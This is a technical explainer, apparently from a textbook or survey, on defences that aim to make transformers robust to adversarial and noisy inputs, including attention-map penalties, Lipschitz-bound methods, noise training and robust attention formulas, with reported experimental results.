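A fair comparison between adversarial training and another remedy requires models of similar size and the same perturbation budget, because accuracy depends heavily on the budget. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained at 4/255, had an accuracy of 66.9% under attack at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

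The leaderboard also accepts only models that always give the same output for the same input, generally have non-zero gradients, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often do little more than mask gradients.

### Penalising changes in the attention map

Adversarial training corrects a model's final answers but leaves it free to change its attention weights under attack. Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021), in *Can't Fool Me*, tried to keep those weights stable too. They trained a transformer with one attention layer to classify YouTube videos, with the loss

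clean error + α × attacked error + β × (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ′‖F

where Aᵢ is the attention map for video i, averaged over the heads, and Aᵢ′ is the map for the attacked version. The last term uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If an attack changes one token's weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 and leaves the other token's weights alone, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Choudhary and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001.

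The attack took a single gradient step, as FGSM does, but limited the step's Euclidean length. It altered the features that other networks had extracted from the video and sound, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could produce the same changes by editing the video itself. The scores below are global average precision (in per cent), which measures how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones.

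| Test videos | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With attention-map penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| All, attacked | 72.9 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| Arts and entertainment, attacked | 74.9 | 84.4 | 88.5 |
| Finance, attacked | 54.5 | 65.1 | 71.5 |

The penalty added 9.1 points to adversarial training on the full set, and 4.2 and 6.4 points on the two subsets. On the full set, it almost closed the gap between attacked and unaltered videos.

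But these scores come from the same one-step attack that Choudhary and colleagues used in training. They also ran DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and found that the model with the penalty required larger changes than the others. This is some independent support, but they did not test the model with PGD or AutoAttack, and a stronger attack can reverse a ranking, as happened with XCiT-L12.

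The penalty also made attention much flatter. The largest weight on any frame fell by about a factor of ten, and the mean squared difference between clean and attacked maps fell from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁸. A model can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every frame equal weight, but then attention selects nothing. Flattening did little harm to accuracy on unaltered videos, perhaps because many frames of a video carry similar information. It could do more harm in a task that depends on a single word or patch. Identical attention maps also don't guarantee identical outputs, because an attack can still change the values that attention averages.

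## Does limiting the sensitivity of attention make a model more robust?

Limiting the sensitivity of attention usually makes vision transformers slightly more robust, but without adversarial training they still misclassify most attacked images. In experiments by Yudin and colleagues, the best penalty on sensitivity raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.1% to 3.6% on one dataset and from 6.9% to 12.0% on another. Limits strict enough to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant have greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers designed several of these methods to keep training stable rather than to resist attacks.

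### Penalising the weight matrices

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, limit the spectral norms (also called the largest singular values) of the query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. They train a vision transformer to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ (‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖² + ‖W_V‖²)

where the sum runs over every head in every layer.

The penalty comes from an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of attention. For N tokens, the bound is

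N(N + 1)(B + δ)² ‖W_V‖ (‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ + 1)

where B is the largest norm the stacked tokens can have and δ is the size of the perturbation. Lowering any of the three matrix norms lowers the bound. But with 196 tokens, N(N + 1) alone is 38,612, and Yudin and colleagues point out that the bound is far from the true value. The penalty can therefore lower the bound a great deal without making the model much less sensitive.

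Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so SpecFormer estimates the largest one by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling the vector to length 1 after each multiplication. The part of the vector that the matrix stretches the most soon outweighs the rest, so the amount of stretching approaches the largest singular value. For example, if a matrix doubles a vector's first entry and leaves the second unchanged, and the starting vector has two equal entries, the first four multiplications stretch the vector by 1.58, 1.84, 1.96 and 1.99, approaching the true value of 2.

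SpecFormer runs one round of this per training step and carries the vectors over to the next step. Hu and colleagues report that SpecFormer takes 1.5 times as long to train as a plain transformer, or 2.5 times as long when both use adversarial training.

The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD. The attack used two steps and a budget of 2/255 on models with ordinary training, and 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 on models with adversarial training. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and "Ti" stands for a tiny model.

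| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with penalty | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 22.4 | 29.5 | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| ViT-S, Imagenette | 48.0 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 67.0 |
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 38.7 | 51.1 |
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-100 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| DeiT-Ti, Imagenette | 13.0 | 26.2 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
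| ConViT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| ConViT-Ti, CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| ConViT-Ti, Imagenette | 40.8 | 28.6 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 10.8 | 11.6 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

The penalty helped in seven of the ten comparisons after ordinary training and in eight of the ten after adversarial training. The gains varied widely and were below one percentage point on ImageNet, the largest dataset.

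Badly chosen penalty strengths are unlikely to explain one of the losses. Hu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of strengths for ViT-S on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, all 12 scored between 31.2% and 32.3%, below the 35.5% of the model without a penalty. With ordinary training, all 12 scored higher than the model without a penalty.

Part of the benefit may come from better training in general. The penalty raised clean accuracy in every adversarial comparison, by 1 to 19 points. The largest gain in robust accuracy, 12.4 points for DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, came with an 8.3-point gain in clean accuracy. A model that classifies more unaltered images correctly can also classify more images correctly under attack, even if it is no less sensitive.

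A two-step attack is also a weak test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of attack and that tests with others, including AutoAttack, are still needed.

### Penalising sensitive attention weights

Yudin and colleagues' regulariser, JaSMin, acts on the attention weights instead of the matrices. It uses the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, g₁ = x₁(1 − x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are a token's two largest attention weights.

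The first form of JaSMin adds the following penalty to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

Σ maxᵢ log g₁(Pᵢ)

Pᵢ is the row of attention weights for token i, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. Because of the maximum, only the most sensitive token in each head contributes to the sum.

A low g₁ rules out moderately concentrated attention. Suppose that training brings g₁ down to 0.16 or less. Since x₂ can't be negative, g₁ is at least x₁(1 − x₁), so

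x₁(1 − x₁) ≤ 0.16

This rearranges to (x₁ − 0.2)(x₁ − 0.8) ≥ 0, which holds only if x₁ is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Each token must therefore either spread its attention or give most of it to one token, possibly itself. Meeting this condition is not enough to keep g₁ low, though. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give g₁ = 0.32, because the second token still has substantial weight.

The second form favours spreading attention. It replaces log g₁ with log(g₁/gₖ), where gₖ = xₖ(1 − xₖ + xₖ₊₁) is the same formula applied to the k-th largest weight. The ratio reaches its minimum of 1 when the k largest weights are equal. With k = 10, no weight can then exceed 0.1, so g₁ can't either. The table compares the two forms for four tokens and k = 3.

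| Attention weights | g₁ | log g₁ | g₁/g₃ | log(g₁/g₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.28 | −1.27 | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.039 | −3.25 | 3.88 | 1.36 |

The first form gives the lowest penalty to the highly concentrated weights in the last row, and the second gives the lowest to the uniform weights. However, the second form also penalises a token very little if it puts all its attention in one place, because g₁ and gₖ are then both zero and Yudin and colleagues add about one millionth to the denominator.

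The second form also does not work directly in language models where each token attends only to earlier ones. The first few tokens have fewer than k weights above zero, so the ratio grows without limit.

### Both penalties on the same model

Yudin and colleagues compared JaSMin with SpecFormer on ViT-B, without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PGD and AutoAttack both had a budget of 2/255, but PGD ran for only four steps, compared with ten for AutoAttack.

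| Dataset and penalty | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 91.05 | 27.47 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, SpecFormer | 90.06 | 28.08 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin with log g₁ | 88.83 | 32.58 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin with ratio, k = 10 | 91.08 | 30.29 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, none | 98.00 | 45.02 | 6.86 |
| Imagenette, SpecFormer | 98.12 | 45.76 | 7.31 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin with ratio, k = 30 | 97.07 | 48.18 | 10.62 |
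| Imagenette, JaSMin with ratio, k = 70 | 96.37 | 46.01 | 11.95 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is probably not due to chance, because the figures are averages over three training runs that differed very little, but it is small in practice. With the first form of JaSMin, the model withstands AutoAttack on about 15 more images in every 1,000 but misclassifies about 22 more when it isn't attacked. The trade-off is better on Imagenette, where the model with k = 70 classifies 51 more images correctly under attack and 16 fewer otherwise.

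The true robust accuracies could be even lower, because these attacks used few steps. The plain CIFAR-100 model, for example, scores 27% under four-step PGD but 2% under AutoAttack at the same budget. SpecFormer's gains under two-step PGD might also shrink under a stronger attack.

SpecFormer changed little in this reproduction, except that its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100 rose by almost one point. Its penalty strength there was 0.01, which Hu and colleagues consider too high. Yudin and colleagues also tried 0.001 and 0.0001, which are within the recommended range, but the AutoAttack score stayed between 1.9% and 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the best SpecFormer and JaSMin settings both scored 4.4%, compared with 2.1% for the plain model, and SpecFormer had higher clean accuracy than JaSMin.

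More regularisation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, JaSMin with k = 30 and a strength of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 98.6% to 95.7% and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 19.7% to 14.7%.

Adversarial training has a far larger effect than these penalties. A ViT-B trained that way scored about 49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The best penalty scored 4.4% at a quarter of that perturbation budget. Yudin and colleagues did not combine JaSMin with adversarial training, so it is unclear whether combining them would do better than adversarial training alone.

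### Controlling the weights directly

A penalty only discourages large weights. Other methods build a limit into the model's layers or apply one after every training step. Most of these methods are meant to stabilise transformer training, in which the loss can oscillate or grow without limit.

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that training instability tends to coincide with highly concentrated attention. They measured concentration by entropy, −Σ xⱼ log xⱼ over a token's attention weights xⱼ. Entropy is zero when one token receives all the weight and about 5.3 when 196 tokens share it equally. They also proved that the lowest possible entropy falls exponentially as the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices grows.

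Their remedy, spectral reparametrisation, replaces each weight matrix W with

γW/‖W‖

Dividing the matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖ gives it a spectral norm of 1, and multiplying by the learned factor γ then sets the norm. This makes the norm change more smoothly during training, but it doesn't put a hard limit on sensitivity because γ can grow.

Zhai and colleagues trained ViT-B with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Ordinary training failed with seven of them, while training with spectral reparametrisation succeeded with all eight, at an average accuracy of 81.4%. They use "robust" to mean that the method tolerates different training settings, not that it resists altered images.

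Fixing γ at 1 gives a hard limit but makes the model much less accurate. With the same simplified recipe and 250 epochs of training, ViT-B reached 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a learned γ and 69.8% with γ fixed at 1.

This research also points to a possible drawback of JaSMin, whose first form can reward the concentration that Zhai and colleagues try to prevent. Yudin and colleagues found that the gradients for the attention matrices did not fade during training, but they checked only the ratio form.

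*LipsFormer* (2023) replaces the parts of a vision transformer that have no global Lipschitz constant, again to make training more stable. Its attention scores depend on the angle between query and key instead of their dot product, so longer vectors don't produce larger scores. Its simpler normalisation subtracts each token's mean but doesn't divide by its spread. LipsFormer also reduces the contribution of each residual block and starts training with matrices whose spectral norm is 1.

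To compare angles, LipsFormer divides each query by √(‖q‖² + ε), where ε is a small positive number. For a query with a single entry, the slope of the result at zero is 1/√ε. If ε is zero, changing the query from −0.001 to 0.001 flips the result from −1 to 1, and so does any smaller change across zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, warn that LipsFormer's published code may have this flaw. They also note that it doesn't limit the weight matrices after training begins.

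Hu and colleagues later tested LipsFormer and the L2 attention described earlier against adversarial attacks. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ViT-S with LipsFormer's components had 4.2% accuracy under two-step PGD, compared with 13.4% with L2 attention and 22.4% with standard attention. Accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 71.1% with LipsFormer's components and 79.7% with L2 attention, compared with 87.1% with standard attention. They suspect that overly strict limits prevent the models from learning enough. But the experiment used pretrained weights, which probably suit standard attention better.

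### Enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues enforce a bound from the first training step to the last. They remove layer normalisation, divide attention scores by d instead of √d, and change the residual connections. Ordinary residual connections make the bound grow with every layer, as described earlier, so they instead use

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

where N is now the number of layers. This average keeps the constant at 1 if the block's own constant is 1. After every update, they also shrink any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a set limit.

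The table shows the results for language models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 39.4 |
| LipsFormer components | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 |
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| Weight norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| Weight norms limited to 16, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |

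The model with a bound of 10 has a meaningful guarantee but is far less accurate than the standard transformer. The model that matches the standard transformer's accuracy has a bound too large to guarantee anything. That bound probably overstates the model's true sensitivity enormously. On one batch of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the standard transformer.

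A much smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare's text had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. How much a strict bound reduces performance may therefore depend on the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still treats it as an open question whether models need the Lipschitz property to train well.

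Newhouse and colleagues ran adversarial attacks only on small image classifiers without attention, so their results do not show that enforced Lipschitz bounds protect transformers. Two of the classifiers had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbation budget grew. The two were also trained with different optimisers, so the bound may not be the only cause.

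### Why errors remain when sensitivity falls

Reducing sensitivity prevents an error only if the attack can no longer overcome the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the next best. A budget of 2/255 lets an attacker shift a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels by a Euclidean length of about 0.43. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the attack reduces this lead at a rate of 40 per unit of length. A shift of 0.05 is then enough to remove the lead. If a regulariser halves the rate, the attack needs a shift of 0.1, which is still well within the budget, so robust accuracy does not change.

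The margin can also shrink along with the sensitivity, as it does when all class scores are scaled down. Newhouse and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that such scaling can give any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant a constant of 1 without making it harder to attack.

Yudin and colleagues found that JaSMin considerably reduced the Jacobian's spectral norm on CIFAR-100 test images, whereas SpecFormer hardly changed the average. Their measurement left out the layer that turns patches into tokens, which JaSMin doesn't regularise. An attacker changes pixels, so this layer can still amplify an attack before it reaches the first attention layer.

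A Jacobian measured at an unaltered image may also not predict the model's sensitivity well at the images an attack reaches. If a token's weights are 0.98 and 0.02, g₁ is only about 0.04. If an attack then makes the two scores equal, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5 and g₁ rises to 0.5, almost 13 times as high. The attack's first steps therefore change the attention weights much less than its later ones. Regions where g₁ is small could also hinder a short gradient-based attack, which is a form of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, the first form of JaSMin gained 5.1 points under PGD but only 1.5 under AutoAttack, which is consistent with masking but doesn't prove it.

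A network trained with SpecFormer can reduce the penalty without becoming less sensitive. Each attention layer multiplies its heads' outputs by a further matrix, which SpecFormer does not penalise. Halving W_V and doubling that matrix lowers the penalty but leaves the layer's output unchanged. The product of the matrix norms can therefore be a misleading measure of sensitivity, even apart from the looseness of multiplied layer bounds described earlier.

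Much stricter limits would avoid some of these problems, but a classifier has to react strongly to some small differences between images. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a transformer's Lipschitz constant down makes learning difficult and leaves accuracy very low, both on clean images and when counting only answers that a proof guarantees. Adversarial training, by contrast, corrects the model where an attack causes an error and leaves it free to remain sensitive elsewhere.

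## What does training with random noise achieve?

Training with random noise makes a model less sensitive, on average, to small changes in its input. This helps against noise and blur like those in the training data. It does little against adversarial attacks, which search for the directions in which the model is still sensitive. The practice is older than transformers, and its theory dates from the early 1990s.

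### From input noise to a penalty on the Jacobian

Suppose a model has a single output y(x) and should produce the target t. During training, we add a noise vector ξ to the input. Its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance η², as with Gaussian noise. If the noise is small, the output is approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ′ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ yᵢⱼ″

where yᵢ′ is the slope with respect to input i and yᵢⱼ″ is a second derivative. Now take the squared error (y(x + ξ) − t)² and average it over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, as do products of two different entries, while ξᵢ² averages to η². This leaves

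(y − t)² + η² Σᵢ (yᵢ′)² + η² (y − t) Σᵢ yᵢᵢ″

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises steep slopes. The third can be negative, so it would make a poor training loss. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it drops out at the minimum. The best prediction for a given x is the average of its possible targets, so at the minimum y − t averages to almost zero. This assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to reach that average. With several outputs, training on noisy inputs then has the same minimum as training on clean inputs with the loss

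squared error + η² ‖J‖F²

where ‖J‖F² is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the sum of all its squared entries. For the earlier function that maps (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, 0.5x₂), it is 9.25, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.0925 to the expected error.

Bishop derived a similar penalty for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities. If a logistic function turns a score a into a probability y, the penalty on the score's slope is weighted by y(1 − y), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Training with noise therefore flattens the score mainly where the model is uncertain.

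The approximation fails when the slope changes within the range of the noise, which can happen in attention, as in the earlier example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) gives a description without that restriction, in which the model in effect learns the target function smoothed by the noise distribution. It also points out that training needs many more presentations of the data to average out the noise. An explicit penalty avoids this. In another 1995 report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop preferred explicit regularisation for most practical applications.

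### Where noise can enter a transformer

The same reasoning applies to noise added anywhere in the network, but the penalty then covers only the part of the model after the noise.

| Where the noise enters | What training discourages |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Sensitivity of the whole model to small, independent pixel changes |
| Word embeddings | Sensitivity to small shifts of the embeddings, usually much smaller than a change of word |
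| Whole tokens, by random replacement or masking | Reliance on any one token, including a token that decides the answer |
| Attention weights, by dropout | Reliance on a few heavily weighted tokens with large values |
| Hidden states | Sensitivity of the later layers only |

Attention dropout sets each attention weight to zero with probability p and divides the remaining weights by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. If the weights are wⱼ and the values are single numbers vⱼ, the output's variance is

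p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ wⱼ² vⱼ²

In the first worked example of self-attention, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 10, 20 and 60, the output is 16.9, and a dropout rate of 10% gives it a standard deviation of about 3.3. If the loss is the squared error of this output, dropout increases the expected loss by exactly the variance of the output.

Attention dropout acts after the softmax and does not change the scores, so this penalty does not target the sensitivity of the weights. If all values are equal, the penalty is lower for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 than for weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, although a small change in the scores can shift the even split more. Attention dropout therefore discourages dependence on one token but can favour weights that are easy to disturb.

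Fixed-size noise in the hidden states has a different weakness, because the model can reduce the noise's effect by making its hidden vectors longer, without becoming any less sensitive to its actual input. Normalising the vectors before adding the noise prevents this. Dropout also prevents it, because the disturbance it causes grows with the length of the vectors. Even then, the layers before the noise can still amplify a change in the pixels.

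Hidden-state noise can also occur in real use. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, studied the noise that analog hardware introduces inside transformers and found that it degrades the higher layers and scatters attention.

### Tests on damaged text and images

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, tested an explicit penalty inspired by the Jacobian norm. They trained a text classifier with the loss

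L + λ ‖∂L/∂h‖

where L is the prediction error and h is the hidden vector that represents the text. They worked with h because words are discrete and have no derivatives. This is also narrower than a penalty on the full Jacobian, since it covers only changes in the output that affect the error. The model was a convolutional network, so the experiment concerns the penalty and not attention.

They replaced up to 30% of the words in the test texts with a placeholder. At 30%, models trained with the best penalty strength were 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than unregularised models on four datasets, and 0.1 to 0.6 points more accurate than models trained with the best dropout rate. A penalty that was too strong (λ = 1) lowered accuracy on film reviews from 80.5% to 79.3% on clean text and from 76.5% to 75.5% with 30% of words replaced.

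The gains were larger when the subject matter changed between training and testing. A model trained on film reviews classified product reviews with 67.5% accuracy without regularisation, 71.6% with dropout and 72.0% with the penalty. Dropout, the simpler method, therefore gave most of the benefit. The penalty needs second derivatives, which raised the training time from about 30 minutes to between 35 and 40.

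Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for transformers in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*. They added Gaussian noise to one image patch at a time and counted how often the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10 training images, the prediction changed in 0.5% of cases for a small vision transformer, compared with 8.3% for ResNet-18 and 36.7% for DenseNet-121, both convolutional networks. The rate was also 8.3% for ConvMixer, which cuts images into patches but has no attention, so the patches alone do not explain the transformer's advantage.

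Vasudeva and colleagues then tried two ways of making the small transformer even less sensitive. One added noisy copies of the training images with the same labels. The other put noise into one random patch and penalised the squared change in the model's output, which for small noise approximates a penalty on the part of the Jacobian for that patch. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with artificial corruptions.

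The gains were largest on noise and blur, which is good evidence that training with random noise improves robustness to similar damage. The evidence is weaker for weather effects and compression. The comparison did not include adversarial attacks.

### When noise hides the right answer

Training with noise can also make a model learn the wrong function. Suppose the correct answer is 1 only if three random bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.25 before the model receives them. If the model receives 1, 1, 1, the chance that the original bits were also 1, 1, 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore always 0. A model that learns this rule makes as few errors as possible on noisy data but is always wrong on a clean 1, 1, 1.

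Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on bit strings with random flips and tested them on clean ones. They used 3,200 random functions, each depending on only a few bits. The transformers generally failed to learn the correct function, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

They did learn sparse parity (whether the number of ones among a few selected bits is odd) and the majority vote of an odd number of bits. For both, the correct function is also the best rule for noisy data.

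The functions that perform best under noise usually have a lower average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, average sensitivity is the sum, over all input bits, of the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer. It is 3 for the parity of three bits and 1.5 for their majority. If each bit flips with probability p, the answer changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity.

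Transformers already favour functions with low sensitivity, and noise in the training data strengthens this preference. In one specially designed case, the transformer learned the correct function only when Peters and colleagues rewarded sensitivity, and only within a narrow range of reward strengths.

These experiments used high noise rates and artificial data, and Peters and colleagues caution that natural datasets may contain too little noise for the effect to appear. The principle still matters for text, because randomly replacing words during training while keeping the label can teach a model to ignore a decisive word such as "not".

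### Noise on every coordinate at once

Average sensitivity considers changes to one coordinate at a time. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose a measure that disturbs all of them together. It starts from an input X of independent standard Gaussian numbers and mixes it with a second, independent input Z of the same kind:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Each entry of Y then has correlation ρ with the matching entry of X. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)f(Y). At ρ = 0.9, the noise stability is 0.9 for the function x₁ and 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the product x₁x₂x₃. The product is less stable because a change in any of its three inputs can change its value.

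For small noise, noise stability and the Jacobian penalty capture the same property. The average squared change in the output is twice the difference between the average of f(X)² and the stability. When ρ is close to 1, that difference is about (1 − ρ) times the average squared length of the gradient.

For larger noise, functions with the same average sensitivity can differ in stability. With inputs of +1 and −1, the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂x₃x₄)/√2 both have an average sensitivity of 2 (for numerical outputs, the definition uses the square of half the change in output). At ρ = 0.5, their stabilities are 0.25 and 0.31, respectively.

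Haris and colleagues wanted a better description of how language models use their input. They found that only about 5 to 10 of 256 tokens had a large influence on the output in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. A theorem based on average sensitivity gave an upper limit of 1,024 such tokens, more than the input contained.

They also calculated the noise stability of a single attention layer without residual connections or normalisation, for random inputs with very long token vectors. If the combined query and key matrix is the identity, each token's score with itself far exceeds its other scores, so it attends only to itself. The stability of each output entry is then ρ times a constant set by the value matrix.

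With a random matrix, each token still puts almost all its attention on one token, but the noise can change which one. The stability then becomes ρ × s(ρ) times the same constant, where s(ρ) is the probability that the same token receives the most attention before and after the noise. With two tokens and ρ = 0.9, s is about 0.80, so the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Trained layers have neither kind of matrix, so the result illustrates how switching attention reduces stability but does not measure the reduction in a real model.

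### The regulariser and its speed-ups

To encourage stability during training, Haris and colleagues make a noisy copy Y of each training sequence X. They keep each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replace it with a random token from the vocabulary. The model M processes both sequences, and training minimises

prediction error − γ Σᵢ M(X)ᵢ M(Y)ᵢ

where the sum runs over the model's output probabilities and γ sets the strength. This takes one extra forward pass per training step. If the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both sequences, the sum is 0.82. If the noise changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.58. But two identical pairs of 0.5 and 0.5 give only 0.5, so the regulariser rewards confidence as well as agreement. SMART's penalty, by contrast, is zero whenever the two outputs match.

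Haris and colleagues tested whether the regulariser makes transformers learn faster on three tasks. Two of them, sparse parity with some wrong labels and modular addition, show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples improves suddenly after a long period without progress. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The third task was next-token prediction on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

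| Task | Iterations without regulariser | Iterations with regulariser | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Not stated | Not stated | About 35% |
| Modular addition | About 4,500 | About 3,300 | 36% |
| Next-token prediction | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75% |

The two percentages are calculated differently. The 75% for next-token prediction is the share of iterations saved. By that measure, the saving on modular addition is 27%; the 36% comes from dividing 4,500 by 3,300, which gives 1.36. The language model was tiny, with four layers, vectors of 30 numbers, a vocabulary of 500 words and 1,000 training examples, so the result may not hold for models of practical size.

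It is unclear why the regulariser speeds up training, and Haris and colleagues call the effect unexpected. For modular addition, each token had a 37.5% chance of being replaced. Changing one of the two numbers changes the correct answer, yet the regulariser rewards the model for keeping its original answer. A model that has learned to add can't fully satisfy the regulariser, so the benefit must come from its effect during learning.

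The experiments measured training speed, performance on unaltered data and stability under noise, but not robustness to attack. The regularised language model remained stable under random token changes while the ordinary one became less stable, which is a form of robustness to noise. But a stable answer can still be wrong, and an attacker chooses replacements instead of drawing them at random.

### Why tolerance of noise leaves attacks open

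Training with noise can even make attacks easier, as an example with a linear classifier shows. Suppose one pixel is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and 10,000 other pixels are +0.02 for the first class and −0.02 for the second. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels and chooses the class by the sign of the sum. It could use only the strong pixel, with a weight of 1, or it could weight every pixel in proportion to its signal, with 0.2 for the strong pixel and 0.004 for each of the others. On clean images, both sets of weights give a sum of 1 or −1.

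| Classifier | Sum of squared weights | Errors under noise with standard deviation 1 | Shift per pixel that an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel only | 1 | 16% | 1 |
| All pixels | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.025 |

For a linear model, the Jacobian penalty is η² times the sum of squared weights, so training with noise favours the classifier that uses all the pixels. This classifier makes about a twelfth as many errors under noise as the other one, because random errors largely cancel, as in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. But an attacker's shifts add up in proportion to the absolute weights, whose sum is 40.2 instead of 1, so it fails under an attack one-fortieth the size.

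In a nonlinear model, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian does not show the same difference either. A Jacobian that scales 100 directions by a factor of 1 has the same squared norm, 100, as one that scales only a single direction by a factor of 10. Random noise produces the same average squared change in both outputs, but an attacker can change the second output ten times as much as the first.

The earlier experiment with ResNet-18 is consistent with this account, since training on noise and other common perturbations gave the network almost no robustness to a strong attack. Randomised smoothing can turn tolerance of noise into a proof of robustness, but the proof applies to a classifier that combines the network's answers for many noisy copies of an input, not to the network itself.

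## Can a different attention formula resist corrupted tokens?

A different attention formula can limit the effect of a few corrupted tokens, but so far it has given little protection against strong attacks. Some formulas replace the weighted average of the values with an estimate that outliers affect less. Others change how the layer compares queries and keys. In tests with AutoAttack, the new formulas raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and the much larger reported gains come from weaker tests. Differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another to cancel noise, can make a small model easier to attack.

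### Why one extreme value can dominate the output

The weighted average that attention computes is also the solution to a least-squares problem. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, describe a token's output as the vector z that minimises

Σⱼ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖²

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ is its value. The derivative with respect to z is 2 Σⱼ aⱼ(z − vⱼ). Because the weights sum to one, the derivative is zero when z = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the usual attention output.

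Squaring the distances gives outliers a strong influence. If four tokens have equal weights and the values 1, 1, 1 and 100, the output is 25.75, which is not close to any of the four values. If an attacker raises the last value to 1,000, the output rises to 250.75.

Minimising the weighted sum of unsquared distances, Σⱼ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖, gives an output of 1 instead. When the values are single numbers, this output is their weighted median, and it stays at 1 however far the last value moves.

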